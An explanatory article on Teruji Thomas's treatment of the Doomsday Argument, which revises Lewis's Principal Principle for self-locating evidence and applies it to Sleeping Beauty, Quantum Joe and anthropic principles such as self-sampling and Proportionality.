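# Teruji Thomas on the Doomsday Argument and deference to objective chance

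## What is the Doomsday Argument, and why does it conflict with known chances?

The Doomsday Argument concludes that humanity will probably die out much sooner than the evidence about wars, asteroids and other threats suggests. It starts from the fact that each person alive today is roughly the 60 or 70 billionth human to be born. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter devised the argument, and the philosopher John Leslie developed it in print from 1989 onwards. There is now a large literature on it, much of it devoted to finding the mistake.

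The philosopher Teruji Thomas wrote *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021) at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. His diagnosis of the Doomsday Argument depends on the link between what people should believe and what they know about chances. He argues that a person who knows that early extinction has a chance of 1/2 should normally believe in it to degree 1/2, and that learning how early she comes in human history gives her no reason to become more confident of it. The Doomsday Argument implies that it does.

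### Credence, chance and evidence

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 to 1. Credences depend on evidence, so reasonable people who know different things may have different credences in the same event. An objective chance is the probability that an event has regardless of what anyone believes. For example, a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, and a tritium atom has a particular chance of decaying within the year.

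In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), the philosopher David Lewis held that we have firm opinions about how credence, or degree of belief, fits together with chance, and he illustrated them with a coin toss. If a person is sure that a coin to be tossed at noon is fair, her credence that it will fall heads should be 50%. Her credence should stay at 50% even if she learns that the coin fell heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, provided she somehow remains certain that the chance this time is 50%. The past tosses bear on the next one only as evidence about the chance, and she is already certain of that. If she is unsure of the chance, her credence in heads should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. For example, if she has credence 27% that the chance is 50%, 22% that it is 35% and 51% that it is 80%, her credence in heads should be 0.27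 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80, or 62%.

Lewis generalises these answers into a rule, the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, that is, a reasonable set of credences for someone who has not yet learned anything. Let X be the proposition that the chance of A, at time t, equals x. Let E be any other evidence that is compatible with X and "admissible" at t. Then:

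C(A | X & E) = x

The vertical bar means "given". If a person knows the chance of an event and all their other evidence is admissible, their credence in the event should equal that chance.

The word "admissible" allows for an exception. Once a person has seen the coin land heads, she should no longer have credence 1/2 in heads, even though she remains certain that the chance just before noon was 1/2. The same holds, a little less strongly, if a reliable witness has told her the result. Such evidence is inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly rather than through the chance. Lewis doesn't define admissibility but gives some sufficient conditions, one of which is that information entirely about the past, up to time t, is as a rule admissible at t. Meacham (2005), in *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, later objected that the content of the principle depends on what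 counts as admissible, and that philosophers disagree about this, as they do in the dispute over Doomsday.

The argument also needs Bayes' rule, which governs how credences change with new evidence. For two rival hypotheses, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the likelihoods, where the likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the evidence. Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, illustrates the rule with an urn. A fair coin toss determines whether the urn holds one ball, numbered 1, or a hundred balls, numbered 1 to 100. Someone draws a ball at random, and it is number 1. This result was certain if the urn held one ball and had a probability of 1 in 100 if it held a hundred, so the odds, which were even before the draw, are now 100 to 1 in favour of the single ball.

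### The argument and its arithmetic

The Doomsday Argument treats people like the balls in the urn. It justifies this with the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), which Bostrom defines as the claim that each observer should reason as though she had been drawn at random from everyone in her reference class. The reference class is the group with which an observer should compare herself, and in the simplest case it contains every human who ever lives. SSA is a rule about which credences to have, so it does not require that a lottery really placed people in history.

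Thomas illustrates the argument with round numbers. In his example, there is a 1/2 chance that humanity goes extinct early, after 100 billion people have lived, and a 1/2 chance that it survives much longer, with 100 quadrillion people living in total. He calls these early doom and late doom. Someone who knows all this then learns that she is the 70 billionth person.

Both outcomes include a 70 billionth person, but under SSA they give her different probabilities of being that person.

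| | Early doom | Late doom |
|---|---|---|
| People who ever live | 100 billion | 100 quadrillion |
| Credence before learning the birth rank | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Likelihood of being the 70 billionth | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 quadrillion |
| Credence after learning the birth rank | about 0.999999 | about 0.000001 |

The likelihoods differ by a factor of a million, so the odds move from 1 to 1 to a million to 1 in favour of early doom. Her credence in late doom falls to 1 in 1,000,001. Her exact rank doesn't affect the result as long as both outcomes include it, so the 5 billionth person and the 99 billionth would reach the same figure. Only the ratio of the two totals matters, and a large ratio can outweigh a high initial credence in late doom. Bostrom starts with a credence of 5% that there will be 200 billion humans in all and 95% that there will be 200 trillion, and the update raises the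 5% to 98%.

Part of the case for SSA rests on examples in which it seems plainly right. Suppose a hundred prisoners are in separate cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red. A prisoner who cannot see the outside of her cell should surely be 90% confident that it is blue. In Bostrom's Incubator example, the number of people varies. A machine creates one observer in cell 1 and tosses a fair coin. On tails it stops, and on heads it creates 99 more observers in cells 2 to 100. An observer who does not yet know her cell gives tails a credence of 1/2. When she learns that she is in cell 1, she raises this to 100/101, just as in the urn case. Bostrom also argues that cosmologists need something like SSA, because in a big enough universe somebody makes every possible observation, so we can test a theory only by asking how probable it was that *we* would make the observations we did.

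The step from the prisoners to the Incubator needs justification, because the number of prisoners is fixed, whereas the number of people in the Incubator, as in Doomsday, depends on a chance event. Both examples also assume that the credence of 1/2 applies *before* a person knows her own place, an assumption Thomas rejects.

### The conflict

In most presentations, the starting credences are rough judgements about nuclear war, asteroids and so on, and it is not absurd to revise them in light of a further consideration. Schwarz points out in *Reasoning about doom* that these presentations also consider only two totals when a great many are possible, and leave out nearly everything else we know, such as the fact that the human population has been growing. Thomas's example removes both complications by stipulating that there are only two outcomes and that the person knows the chance of each.

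The person knows that late doom has a chance of 1/2, but she ends up with a credence in it of about one in a million. This violates the Principal Principle unless her birth rank is inadmissible evidence, like seeing how the coin landed.

A person's birth rank does not seem to reveal the outcome, since the 70 billionth person exists under both early and late doom, and her surroundings may be the same in both. That some 70 billion people have lived so far is a fact about the past, which Lewis counts as admissible. Stated without reference to oneself, this fact is equally probable on either outcome, so it does not change their probabilities. The factor of a million arises only when someone learns "I am the 70 billionth". Lewis framed his principle for propositions about what the world is like and set aside cases where people are unsure who or when in the world they are, so he does not settle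 whether such information is admissible.

The conflict is less deep on one reading of the argument's history, which attributes it to Leslie's and Bostrom's formulation rather than to Carter's own method. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* notes that Carter never published on Doomsday as such and that Leslie worked from rumours of Carter's version. In the anthropic arguments that Carter did publish, he compared rival theories, never the outcomes of a chance event. The paper builds a Doomsday Argument that follows this practice, with possible totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion people. Learning her birth rank then changes a person's credences about the chance of early doom, but her credence in early doom itself stays within the range of values she thought the chance might have. If she starts with her credence spread evenly over all chances from 0 to 1, she ends with a credence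 of about 86% in early doom, compared with 99.9% in the standard version. If she is certain that the chance is 1/2, her credence stays at 1/2.

### Quantum Joe

Bostrom saw this conflict and defended SSA against it. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he describes an amateur scientist, Joe, who has discovered that he is the only observer in the cosmos so far. Joe builds a quantum device that outputs a single digit, with a 1 in 10 chance for each possible digit. He connects it to a machine that will create ten thousand clones of him unless the digit is zero. If it is zero, there will never be another observer.

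Joe knows that he is the first observer. Under SSA, the probability of his being first is 1 if he is the only observer ever, and 1 in 10,001 if the clones appear. Learning that he is first therefore moves the odds from 9 to 1 against zero to about 1,100 to 1 in its favour. So before he switches the device on, Joe should be about 99.9% confident of a result that he knows has a 10% chance.

Bostrom replies that Joe's knowledge of his own position in the species is inadmissible, so the Principal Principle does not apply to him. On Lewis's analysis, chances summarise patterns of impersonal facts about the world, which do not include who someone is or when they exist. Someone who has this information may have to depart from the chances. Joe can then consistently believe that the chance of zero is 10% while his own credence in that outcome is close to 1.

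The position is consistent, but the defence of it is weak. Lewis's witness has inadmissible evidence because news of the toss's result has reached her, whereas no news of the digit has reached Joe, since there is no digit yet. Chances leave out facts about one's own place, but this shows at most that such facts *could* make credence differ from chance, and Bostrom grants that normally they do not. He also calls Joe's second-guessing of quantum physics "deeply counterintuitive", together with a companion case in which Eve, one of the first two humans, knows that a pregnancy would lead to billions of descendants and concludes that her risk of conceiving is below one in a billion. His own solution is to let the reference class vary, so that SSA no longer compels these conclusions.

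Leslie rejected the conclusion about Eve on different grounds. He thought the reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant parts of the future are already as good as determined. Bostrom replies that determinism has no bearing on whether SSA applies, and that we can in any case judge SSA by what it would imply in a world we knew to be deterministic.

### The asteroid and the "trumping" objection

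Northcott makes the same point in *A Dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* with a less exotic case. Astronomers discover an asteroid a few days away and use well-established science to calculate a probability of 0.5 that it will hit the Earth and kill everyone. No expert disputes the figure. Northcott argues that nobody should adjust it in light of their birth rank, because the observation "trumps" the Doomsday Argument. It replaces whatever people believed before, just as a later observation that raised the figure to 0.75 would replace the 0.5.

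Northcott adds two variations. In the first, a second asteroid approaches Mars with the same probability of impact. Few human lives depend on Mars, so a believer in the Doomsday Argument adjusts the probability for the Earth but not for Mars, although the physical evidence is the same for both. In the second, the Earth's fate depends on a single quantum event with two equally probable results. Northcott writes that departing from 0.5 here would mean contradicting a law of nature and believing in miracles, but this is too strong. An event with a chance of 1/2 is not a miracle, and a person can accept the law that fixes the chance while her credence differs from it, as Bostrom's Joe does. She would, however, have difficulty explaining why it should differ.

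Northcott takes the Doomsday Argument to lower the probability of impact, because the average future it forecasts for humanity is much longer than a few days. Under the SSA arithmetic above, the argument instead raises that probability, because an impact now would make the total number of people as small as it can still be, and our birth rank is more likely if the total is smaller. The objection still holds, since adjusting the astronomers' figure upward is no more attractive than adjusting it downward.

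If the argument leaves the 0.5 probability unchanged, it avoids the objection but adds nothing to the empirical evidence. Northcott allows that it might help to set a person's credences before she has any empirical evidence. Some of that influence might survive if later evidence leaves the probability uncertain, but none survives if the probability is precisely known. He credits an earlier, unpublished paper by Brian Weatherson with a version of the worry.

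### Thomas's paper

The asteroid case relies on intuition to make deference to the known probability look obviously right. It gives no general rule for when people who know their own place should still defer to the chances. Thomas tries to supply one in his paper. The first version, a draft from February 2021, appeared as GPI Working Paper 2-2021, and a revised version followed that summer as Working Paper 8-2021. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists the paper as a manuscript, with no journal.

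Thomas says that his conclusions about the Doomsday Argument and Sleeping Beauty (a puzzle about a woman who wakes without knowing what day it is) are well represented in the literature. On Doomsday, Dieks (2007) argued in *Reasoning about the future* that our ordinary probability judgements already reflect our place in history, so we need not correct them for it again. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, resisted the argument for a different reason, that each of us is more likely to exist at all if our species is long-lived. Thomas claims credit for deriving both of his conclusions from a single principle about the role of objective chance. The principle revises Lewis's and ties credence to chance at the point where a person knows who and when she is.

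## How does Thomas restate the rule of following the chances?

Thomas begins with an existing version of the Principal Principle, PP1, which has counterexamples. He narrows it to PP2, which avoids the counterexamples but hardly ever applies. He then replaces PP2 with the rule he defends, which he calls PP.

All three are constraints on a person's ur-prior, a set of credences that encodes her judgements, prior to any evidence, about how strongly any evidence would support any hypothesis. Her current credences should be the ur-prior conditioned on everything she now knows. As long as she only gains evidence, this gives the same results as ordinary updating, in which she conditions her previous credences on what she has just learned. The results differ when she forgets something, because she has learned nothing new to update on but can still condition the ur-prior on the evidence she has left.

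### PP1 and its counterexamples

Thomas takes PP1 from Meacham and from unpublished work by the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Let Cr be the ur-prior, and let f be a function that gives the chance of any hypothesis H conditional on any evidence E. Cr_f is the ur-prior conditioned on the further hypothesis that f gives the true chances. Then:

Cr_f(H | E) = f(H | E)

Under PP1, a person's credence in H given E should equal the chance of H given E. Because the credence and the chance are both conditional on E, PP1 needs no exception for inadmissible evidence. If E includes the fact that the coin landed heads, the chance of heads given E is 1, so the credence should be 1 too. If E includes a report of tails from a witness who is right nine times in ten, the chance of heads given E is 1/10, and so the credence should also be 1/10.

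Conditional chances make sense even if the world is deterministic. The chance of heads is 0 or 1 given a complete microscopic description of the toss, but it may well be 1/2 given an ordinary description of someone flipping a fair coin. Thomas therefore treats coin tosses as chancy whether or not the underlying physics is deterministic.

PP1 fails in a case he calls Topper Comes Up. Suzy is about to toss a coin that she knows to be fair, and she introduces the name "Topper" for whichever side will come up. Her credence that Topper comes up is then rightly 1. But Topper is either heads or tails, and each side has a 1/2 chance of coming up, so she also knows that the chance of Topper coming up is 1/2. Chance concerns how the toss could have gone, and the side she named could have landed face down. Her credence is still 1 because it concerns what she can rule out, and the way she introduced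 the name lets her rule out that outcome.

The word "I" causes the same trouble. In The Sheds, Carlos and his twin Ramon are in separate dark, windowless sheds. A fair coin toss decided who went where. On heads, Ramon went into Shed 1 and Carlos into Shed 2, and on tails they went the other way round. Just before noon, partial amnesia makes both twins forget which one they are, though they remember the set-up. Each can reason that, whichever twin he is and whichever shed this is, that twin had a 1/2 chance of ending up in that shed. So the chance that "I am in this shed" is 1/2, yet each twin is certain of it.

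### Neutral hypotheses

PP2 keeps the formula of PP1 but applies it only when E and H are neutral, a term Thomas takes from David Chalmers. A hypothesis is neutral if it picks out the same possible worlds no matter who one is or what one's terms turn out to refer to. "The coin lands heads" is plausibly neutral, but "Topper comes up" is not. If Topper is heads, it picks out the worlds where the coin lands heads, and if Topper is tails, it picks out the worlds where the coin lands tails.

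This restriction limits Suzy very little. The hypothesis that Topper is heads isn't neutral, for example, but she knows that Topper is heads if and only if the coin lands heads. PP2 fixes her credence in the coin landing heads at 1/2, so her credence that Topper is heads must also be 1/2. She does need a neutral description of the chances themselves, because someone who knows only that the chance of heads is x, where x happens to be 1/4, has no reason to have credence 1/4 in heads.

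Hypotheses about oneself are harder to replace with neutral ones. Philosophers represent them using centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a centre, which is a person and a time in that world, marking who and when one might be. Suppose that in some world Carlos is sitting at noon and Ramon is not. "I am sitting" is then true when the world is centred on Carlos at noon and false when it is centred on Ramon at noon. A neutral hypothesis, such as "Someone is sitting", describes only the world, so it must be true at both centres or false at both. Hence no neutral hypothesis is equivalent to "I am sitting".

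Ordinary evidence includes many such facts. A person who knows that she is sitting, or that she is about to watch a coin toss, has evidence that isn't neutral, so PP2 doesn't constrain her. It applies only to someone with essentially no idea who, where or when she is. Thomas finds this unacceptable, because the Principal Principle is supposed to express a platitude about how ordinary people should respond to known chances. He considers keeping PP2 and adding other principles to cover ordinary people, but he thinks this is "back-to-front", because the rule ought to apply directly to ordinary people and it hardly matters what it implies for people who are completely lost.

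### PP

PP applies directly to people who know their place in the world. Thomas calls evidence fully self-locating if it leaves open at most one centre in each possible world. Someone with such evidence may not know which world is actual, but she knows who and when she is in each world that might be actual. He calls a hypothesis "I am G" merely self-locating, relative to background evidence E, if it picks out exactly one centre in every world compatible with E, and so rules out none of those worlds.

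If E and H are neutral, and "I am G" is merely self-locating relative to E, then PP requires:

Cr_f(H | E and "I am G") = f(H | E)

For example, let E be the fact that Suzy tosses a fair coin exactly once, let H be the hypothesis that it lands heads, and let "I am G" be "I am Suzy and I am about to toss the coin". The chance of heads given E is 1/2, so Suzy's credence in heads should be 1/2. "I am G" appears only on the left of the equation because chances concern what the world is like, not who anyone is in it. Her credence in H should equal the chance of H given E whichever centre her evidence picks out in each world.

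Thomas presents PP as a natural development of what Lewis intended. Lewis stated his principle for credences over possible worlds without centres, but he applied it to ordinary people watching coin tosses. These people know who they are, so their evidence implicitly supplied a centre for each world. Lewis wrote that centres are needed explicitly only when "one's credence might be divided between different possibilities within a single world", and fully self-locating evidence rules out such division. This is good support for requiring a single centre in each world, but weaker support for Thomas's further claim that the rule holds no matter which centres they are. Lewis later denied that claim in the case of Sleeping Beauty.

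Nobody ever knows exactly what time it is, but Thomas argues that a person's evidence can still be fully self-locating, because it may single out an instant in each world even if she has no idea what the clocks show. If her evidence is too coarse for that, we can treat each longer unit, such as a minute, as one time. But her evidence must locate her equally precisely however the world turns out. Evidence that left one minute open if the coin fell heads and two if it fell tails would not qualify.

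Schwarz raises another difficulty for versions of the rule that refer to present chances. If a person believes it is Monday when it is Tuesday, such a rule ties her credence to what she expects Tuesday's chances to be, and it is hard to see why she should go by those. PP does not refer to a time, because f gives chances conditional on evidence.

### Sleeping Beauty

Before turning to the Doomsday Argument, Thomas tests PP mainly on the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Elga (2000) made popular in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. On Sunday night Beauty learns what will happen to her. After she falls asleep, researchers will toss a fair coin. They will wake her on Monday, tell her a few minutes later that it is Monday, and put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, she will sleep through Tuesday. If it landed tails, they will erase her memory of Monday and wake her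 again on Tuesday. When she first wakes, she cannot tell which day it is. The puzzle is how confident she should then be that the coin landed heads.

On Sunday night Beauty's evidence is fully self-locating. She is Beauty on Sunday night in both the heads world and the tails world, so by PP her credence in heads should be 1/2. It should also be 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, because she is then Beauty on Monday in both worlds.

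When she first wakes, for all she knows it is heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. PP does not apply directly because the tails world has two centres, so Thomas derives her credences from what she should believe if she learned more.

- Suppose she learned that it is either heads-Monday or tails-Monday, or in other words that this is her first waking. Each world would then have one centre, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. Since she updates by conditioning, she must already give heads-Monday and tails-Monday equal credence.
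- Suppose instead she learned that it is either heads-Monday or tails-Tuesday, or in other words that this is her last waking. Again each world would have one centre, and her credence in heads should be 1/2. So she must already give heads-Monday and tails-Tuesday equal credence.

The three possibilities are therefore equally probable, and her credence in heads is 1/3. Philosophers who accept this answer are known as thirders.

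Elga reached the same number differently, holding that Beauty should be indifferent between Monday and Tuesday if the coin fell tails, because her evidence is the same on both days. Critics of indifference reply that symmetrical evidence may not justify exactly equal credences, and that Beauty's credences in the two days might be imprecise. Thomas derives the equal probability of the two days, rather than assuming it, by applying the known chance of the coin in two different situations.

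His argument still depends on treating the first and last wakings alike when following the chances, and a person who rejects indifference might reject this too. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, examine views on which people may favour some of their possible places in the world over others. Such a bias would help against the sceptical worry that we are Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation and have false memories, but they find that it leads to puzzles about deference to chance. For example, if Beauty thinks tails-Monday twice as probable as tails-Tuesday, her credence in heads-Monday cannot equal her credence in each of them. Her credence in heads will therefore depart from 1/2 either when she learns that this is her first waking or when she learns that it is her last. Anyone with a good reason to be biased about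 her place therefore has a reason to doubt PP.

### Halfers and double halfers

Halfers hold that Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes. She knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed, so she seems to learn nothing new about the coin by waking. Halfers disagree about what her credence should be once she learns that it is Monday.

| Credence in heads | Sunday night | On waking | After learning it is Monday |
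|---|---|---|---|
| Thirders | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Double halfers | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewis defended the halfer view in 2001. On his account, when Beauty wakes, she gives credence 1/2 to heads-Monday and splits her credence in tails equally between the two days, giving 1/4 to each. When she learns that it is Monday, she rules out tails-Tuesday, and her credence in heads rises to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3, even though she knows that the chance of heads is 1/2. Lewis accepted this and held that "it is Monday" is inadmissible evidence because it gives her information about the future.

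Thomas replies that this claim is hard to justify independently or to fit into a systematic account of admissibility. Beauty's evidence on Monday has much the same structure as her evidence on Sunday, since on both days she knows exactly where she is in each world. So it is hard to see why she should follow the chances on Sunday but not on Monday.

Wilhelm (2021), in *Centering the Principal Principle*, adds that "it is Monday" seems to be about the present, and that evidence about the future can change a credence without being inadmissible. He imagines Billy, who expects two fair coin tosses and has credence 3/4 that at least one will land heads. When Billy learns that one of the coins is lost, he lowers his credence to 1/2. The example is less damaging to Lewis than it looks, because the loss of the coin lowers the chance itself. Billy therefore follows the chances throughout, whereas on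 Lewis's view Beauty's credence changes without any change in the chance.

Thirders must also explain a departure from chance, because they hold that Beauty, on waking, should have credence 1/3 in an event that she knows has a chance of 1/2. Thomas can explain it with a general test, which is to count the centres that her evidence leaves open in each world. We can apply this test without first deciding what her credence ought to be. Lewis has no comparable test that makes "it is Monday" inadmissible.

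Double halfers keep Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 throughout, so they follow the chance of the coin at every stage. But then Beauty cannot update by conditioning. If she gives heads-Monday a credence of 1/2 and tails-Tuesday any credence above zero, conditioning on "it is Monday" raises her credence in heads above 1/2. Double halfers therefore need another updating rule, and Thomas points to problems with such rules.

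Conitzer (2016) examines one of them, the Halfer Rule, under which a person updates her beliefs about the world only on the part of her evidence that concerns the world and not her place in it. "It is Monday" rules out no world, so it does not change her credence in heads. He argues that in a simple example the rule prescribes credences that nobody could reasonably hold, and that they badly violate the Reflection Principle, which requires people's present credences to agree with the ones they expect to have later. To see how this can happen, suppose researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days however they land. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, and erase her memory in between. Beforehand, her credence that the coins match is 1/2. If she wakes and sees heads, all she learns about the world is that she sees heads on at least one day. This rules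 out two tails and leaves three equally probable results, one of which is a match, so her credence falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees tails, so she knows on Sunday that it will fall whatever she sees. Thirder reasoning keeps it at 1/2, because she would see heads on two days if both coins landed heads and on only one day if they differed.

A further objection affects halfers of both kinds. Schwarz, in *Wilhelm and Lando on centred credence and chance*, adds a second fair coin to the original experiment. The researchers toss the first coin on Monday, after Beauty wakes, and the second on Tuesday, with no effect on her. She can now ask whether *today's* coin will land heads. Suppose she has credence 1/2 that Monday's coin lands heads and is not certain that it is Monday. The probability calculus then requires her credence in heads for today's coin to be greater than 1/2. With Lewis's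 figures it is 5/8, even if someone holds the coin up in front of her and assures her that it is fair. The thirder's figure is 1/2. Schwarz, a halfer, rejects the thirder's answer but admits that naive intuition favours it.

*Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty* (2012) rejects the halfer answer and suggests that objective chance plays an under-appreciated role in the puzzle. Bradley defended the halfer view in reply. More recently, Button, Rothschild and Spectre (2023) argue in *Too clever by halving* that the view is untenable. Thomas claims that it would be much harder for halfers to combine their answer with a systematic updating rule and a natural version of the Principal Principle, though he does not claim to refute every halfer.

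### Gallow's and Wilhelm's alternatives

Gallow (2020) repairs the link between credence and chance differently. *Expert Deference De Se* treats the chances as one kind of expert, along with a person's doctor and her better-informed future self. A patient should not match her credence in "I am sick" to her doctor's credence in "I am sick", because the doctor's thought is about the doctor. Gallow generalises the principles of deference to cover such cases, and cases where people are unsure what would make their own thoughts true, as Suzy is with Topper. Thomas finds the same two difficulties in PP1, but he deals with them by limiting which hypotheses his rule covers, and he offers a rule only for chance.

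Wilhelm instead changes what can have a chance. He starts from a proof that Lewis's original principle goes wrong in a version of Sleeping Beauty where the toss takes place on Monday evening. Heads has a known chance of 1/2 when Beauty wakes, so her credence in heads should be 1/2. The chance is still 1/2 after she learns that it is Monday, so her credence in heads given Monday should also be 1/2. And if the coin lands heads she wakes only on Monday, so her credence in "heads and Monday" equals her credence in heads. By the definition of conditional probability:

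Cr(heads | Monday) = Cr(heads and Monday) / Cr(Monday)

1/2 = (1/2) / Cr(Monday)

It follows that Cr(Monday) = 1. Beauty must be certain that it is Monday, although waking on Tuesday would seem exactly the same to her.

Wilhelm's solution is to allow centred chances, which are chances of hypotheses about one's own place and can differ from one person to another. He gives the ordinary hypothesis that the coin lands heads a chance of 1/2, but a centred version of it a chance of 1/3 for Beauty when she wakes. He derives this number from frequencies. If researchers repeated the experiment many times, about two-thirds of her wakings would fall on Monday, and the coin would land heads after about half of those. On his view, chances belong to the best summary of such facts. He suggests that physics may need centred chances too, for much the same reason Bostrom thinks cosmologists need the Self-Sampling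 Assumption.

Schwarz disputes both the proof and the solution. The proof assumes that Beauty's evidence on waking amounts to the history of the world so far. But she also knows that she is awake *now*, and thirders usually regard this as inadmissible, so they need not accept that Lewis's principle gives heads a credence of 1/2 when she wakes. Schwarz also doubts that "the coin lands heads" has a centred version, since its truth does not vary from day to day within a world. "Today's coin lands heads" does vary, but thirders give it a credence of 1/2. They give a credence of 1/3 to the Monday coin landing heads, and it is highly implausible that a fair coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads.

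Under PP, the proof fails at the same step, and no new kind of chance is needed. Beauty's evidence on waking is compatible with one centre if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so PP does not require her credence in heads to be 1/2 until she learns which day it is.

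## What does the rule say about Doomsday, and how does it compare with other anthropic principles?

In Thomas's example, early doom and late doom each have a chance of 1/2, and someone learns that she is the 70 billionth person. We assume everyone has the same lifespan, so we can count each life as one unit of time. There is exactly one 70 billionth person however history turns out, so her evidence is consistent with exactly one centre in each world. PP therefore applies directly, and her credence in early doom should be 1/2.

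The assumption about lifespans matters because a centre is a person at a time. If the 70 billionth person would live twice as long under late doom and had no idea how old she was, twice as many centres would be compatible with her evidence in the late-doom world, and PP would not apply. People usually know roughly how old they are, so this is a minor complication.

Thomas accepts that learning her birth rank multiplies the odds of early doom by a million. But if she should end with even odds, she must have started with odds of a million to one in favour of late doom (a credence of about 0.999999). He grants that this looks "ridiculously" confident, but replies that she was then in a ridiculous position, with essentially no idea who, where or when she was. Nobody has ever been in that position, he argues, so we should not be troubled if the right credences for it are surprising. The Doomsday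 Argument instead sets her credence at 1/2 in that position, so it departs from the chance once she is in the familiar position of knowing her birth rank.

Real people never pass from the first state to the second. Someone who knows that early and late doom differ only in a future event already knows that she was born early enough to exist either way. Her evidence may be fully self-locating even if she doesn't know how many people came before her. If she then reads that it was about 70 billion, her credence in early doom should hardly change.

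The defence is weaker for Bostrom's Incubator, in which a fair coin toss determines whether a machine creates one observer or a hundred. On Thomas's view, an observer who does not know her cell number should have credence 100/101 that there are a hundred observers, and 1/2 once she learns that she is in cell 1. Her initial state is unusual but not unimaginable, since she knows how she came to exist but not which cell she is in. Thomas therefore needs a positive argument for the high credence, which he bases on a principle he calls Proportionality.

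### Proportionality

Proportionality extends PP to people whose evidence leaves several centres open in a world. Let E be a neutral hypothesis and f the known chances. Then:

Cr_f(I am F | I am G, and E) = N_f(F and G | E) / N_f(G | E)

N_f(G | E) is the expected number of centres that are G. To calculate it, we multiply the number of such centres in each world by the chance of that world given E, and add up the results.

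In the Doomsday example, let G be "I am a human being", and count each life as one centre. The expected number of humans is half of 100 billion plus half of 100 quadrillion, or slightly more than 50 quadrillion. Late doom contributes 50 quadrillion of these, so the credence in late doom is 1,000,000/1,000,001. Now let G be "I am the 70 billionth human". The expected number is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and early doom contributes 1/2, so the credence in early doom is 1/2, as PP requires.

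Thomas derives Proportionality from PP by generalising his argument about Sleeping Beauty. If a person learned that she was at one of two centres in different worlds, she would have fully self-locating evidence, and PP would require her to divide her credence between the centres in proportion to the chances of their worlds. Since she updates by conditioning, her credences in the two centres must already be in that ratio.

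Comparing two centres in the same world takes an extra step. Suppose Beauty is certain to wake on both Monday and Tuesday, and someone far away tosses a fair coin. PP requires her to give "Monday and heads" the same credence as "Tuesday and tails", because these belong to different worlds and the coin is fair. For the same reason, she must give "Monday and heads" the same credence as "Monday and tails". So Monday and Tuesday have equal credence within the tails world, and a parallel argument applies to the heads world. In general, every centre that is G receives credence in proportion to the chance of its world. Adding up the credences of the centres that are also F gives the formula.

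The proof assumes that there is some neutral hypothesis, like the one about the distant coin, whose chance given E is neither 0 nor 1. It also assumes that there are hypotheses that sort worlds by how many centres are F and G, and that single out centres within them. Thomas concedes that requiring a further chance event is a real restriction, but thinks it would be odd if Proportionality held only where such an event was available. This seems right, since a coin toss elsewhere should not affect how Beauty divides her credence between two days.

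Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, defend a rival to Proportionality called Proportion, on which a person's prior credence that she is F equals the expected *proportion* of observers' time that is F. Suppose one has not yet learned anything about one's place among humans. The proportion of observers' time belonging to the first 100 billion humans is 1 under early doom and one in a million under late doom. If prior credences follow the chances, Proportion sets one's credence of being among them at the average, slightly more than 1/2, which leads to the Doomsday conclusion. Proportionality avoids that conclusion because it divides an expected 100 billion by an expected 50 quadrillion, giving a credence of about 1 in 500,000.

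### Uniformity and self-sampling

Two consequences of Proportionality correspond to the two standard principles of anthropic reasoning. The first, Uniformity, says that if "I am G" and "I am G′" are both merely self-locating, a person who knows that one of them is true should give them equal credence. This follows because each has an expected number of exactly 1.

Uniformity resembles Bostrom's Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSA), on which a person should reason as if her present moment were a random sample from all the observer-moments in her reference class. SSSA has trouble with infinite worlds because there is no entirely reasonable way to sample at random from an infinite set. Uniformity avoids this difficulty because it never involves more than two centres in each world. Thomas does not claim to have solved every problem about infinity, and Proportionality gives no answer when the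 expected number of centres is infinite.

Uniformity also has no reference class. Olum gives an example in which the choice of class matters a great deal. God tosses a coin and creates ten humans in ten rooms on heads, or the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in other rooms on tails. A human in one of the first ten rooms wonders how the coin fell. Self-sampling makes her 99% confident of heads if her reference class includes chimpanzees, but gives her a credence of 1/2 if it doesn't. She therefore has to settle whether chimpanzees count as observers, although she knows she isn't a chimpanzee. Proportionality gives her a credence of 1/2 whatever she thinks about chimpanzees, because the expected number of humans is ten on either outcome.

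Bostrom uses the freedom to choose a reference class to escape the Doomsday Argument, but Thomas does not need that freedom. Thomas does exclude some centres, since a person may know *a priori* that she is not a rock, but this restriction does not affect the Doomsday Argument.

### Weighting and self-indication

The second consequence, Weighting, concerns neutral hypotheses:

Cr_f(H | E, and I am G) = [N_f(G | H and E) / N_f(G | E)] × f(H | E)

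A person should begin with the chance of H and multiply it by a factor that is large if there tend to be many Gs when H is true. For late doom, before she knows her birth rank, the factor is 100 quadrillion divided by about 50 quadrillion, or almost 2. Multiplying the chance of 1/2 by this factor gives almost 1.

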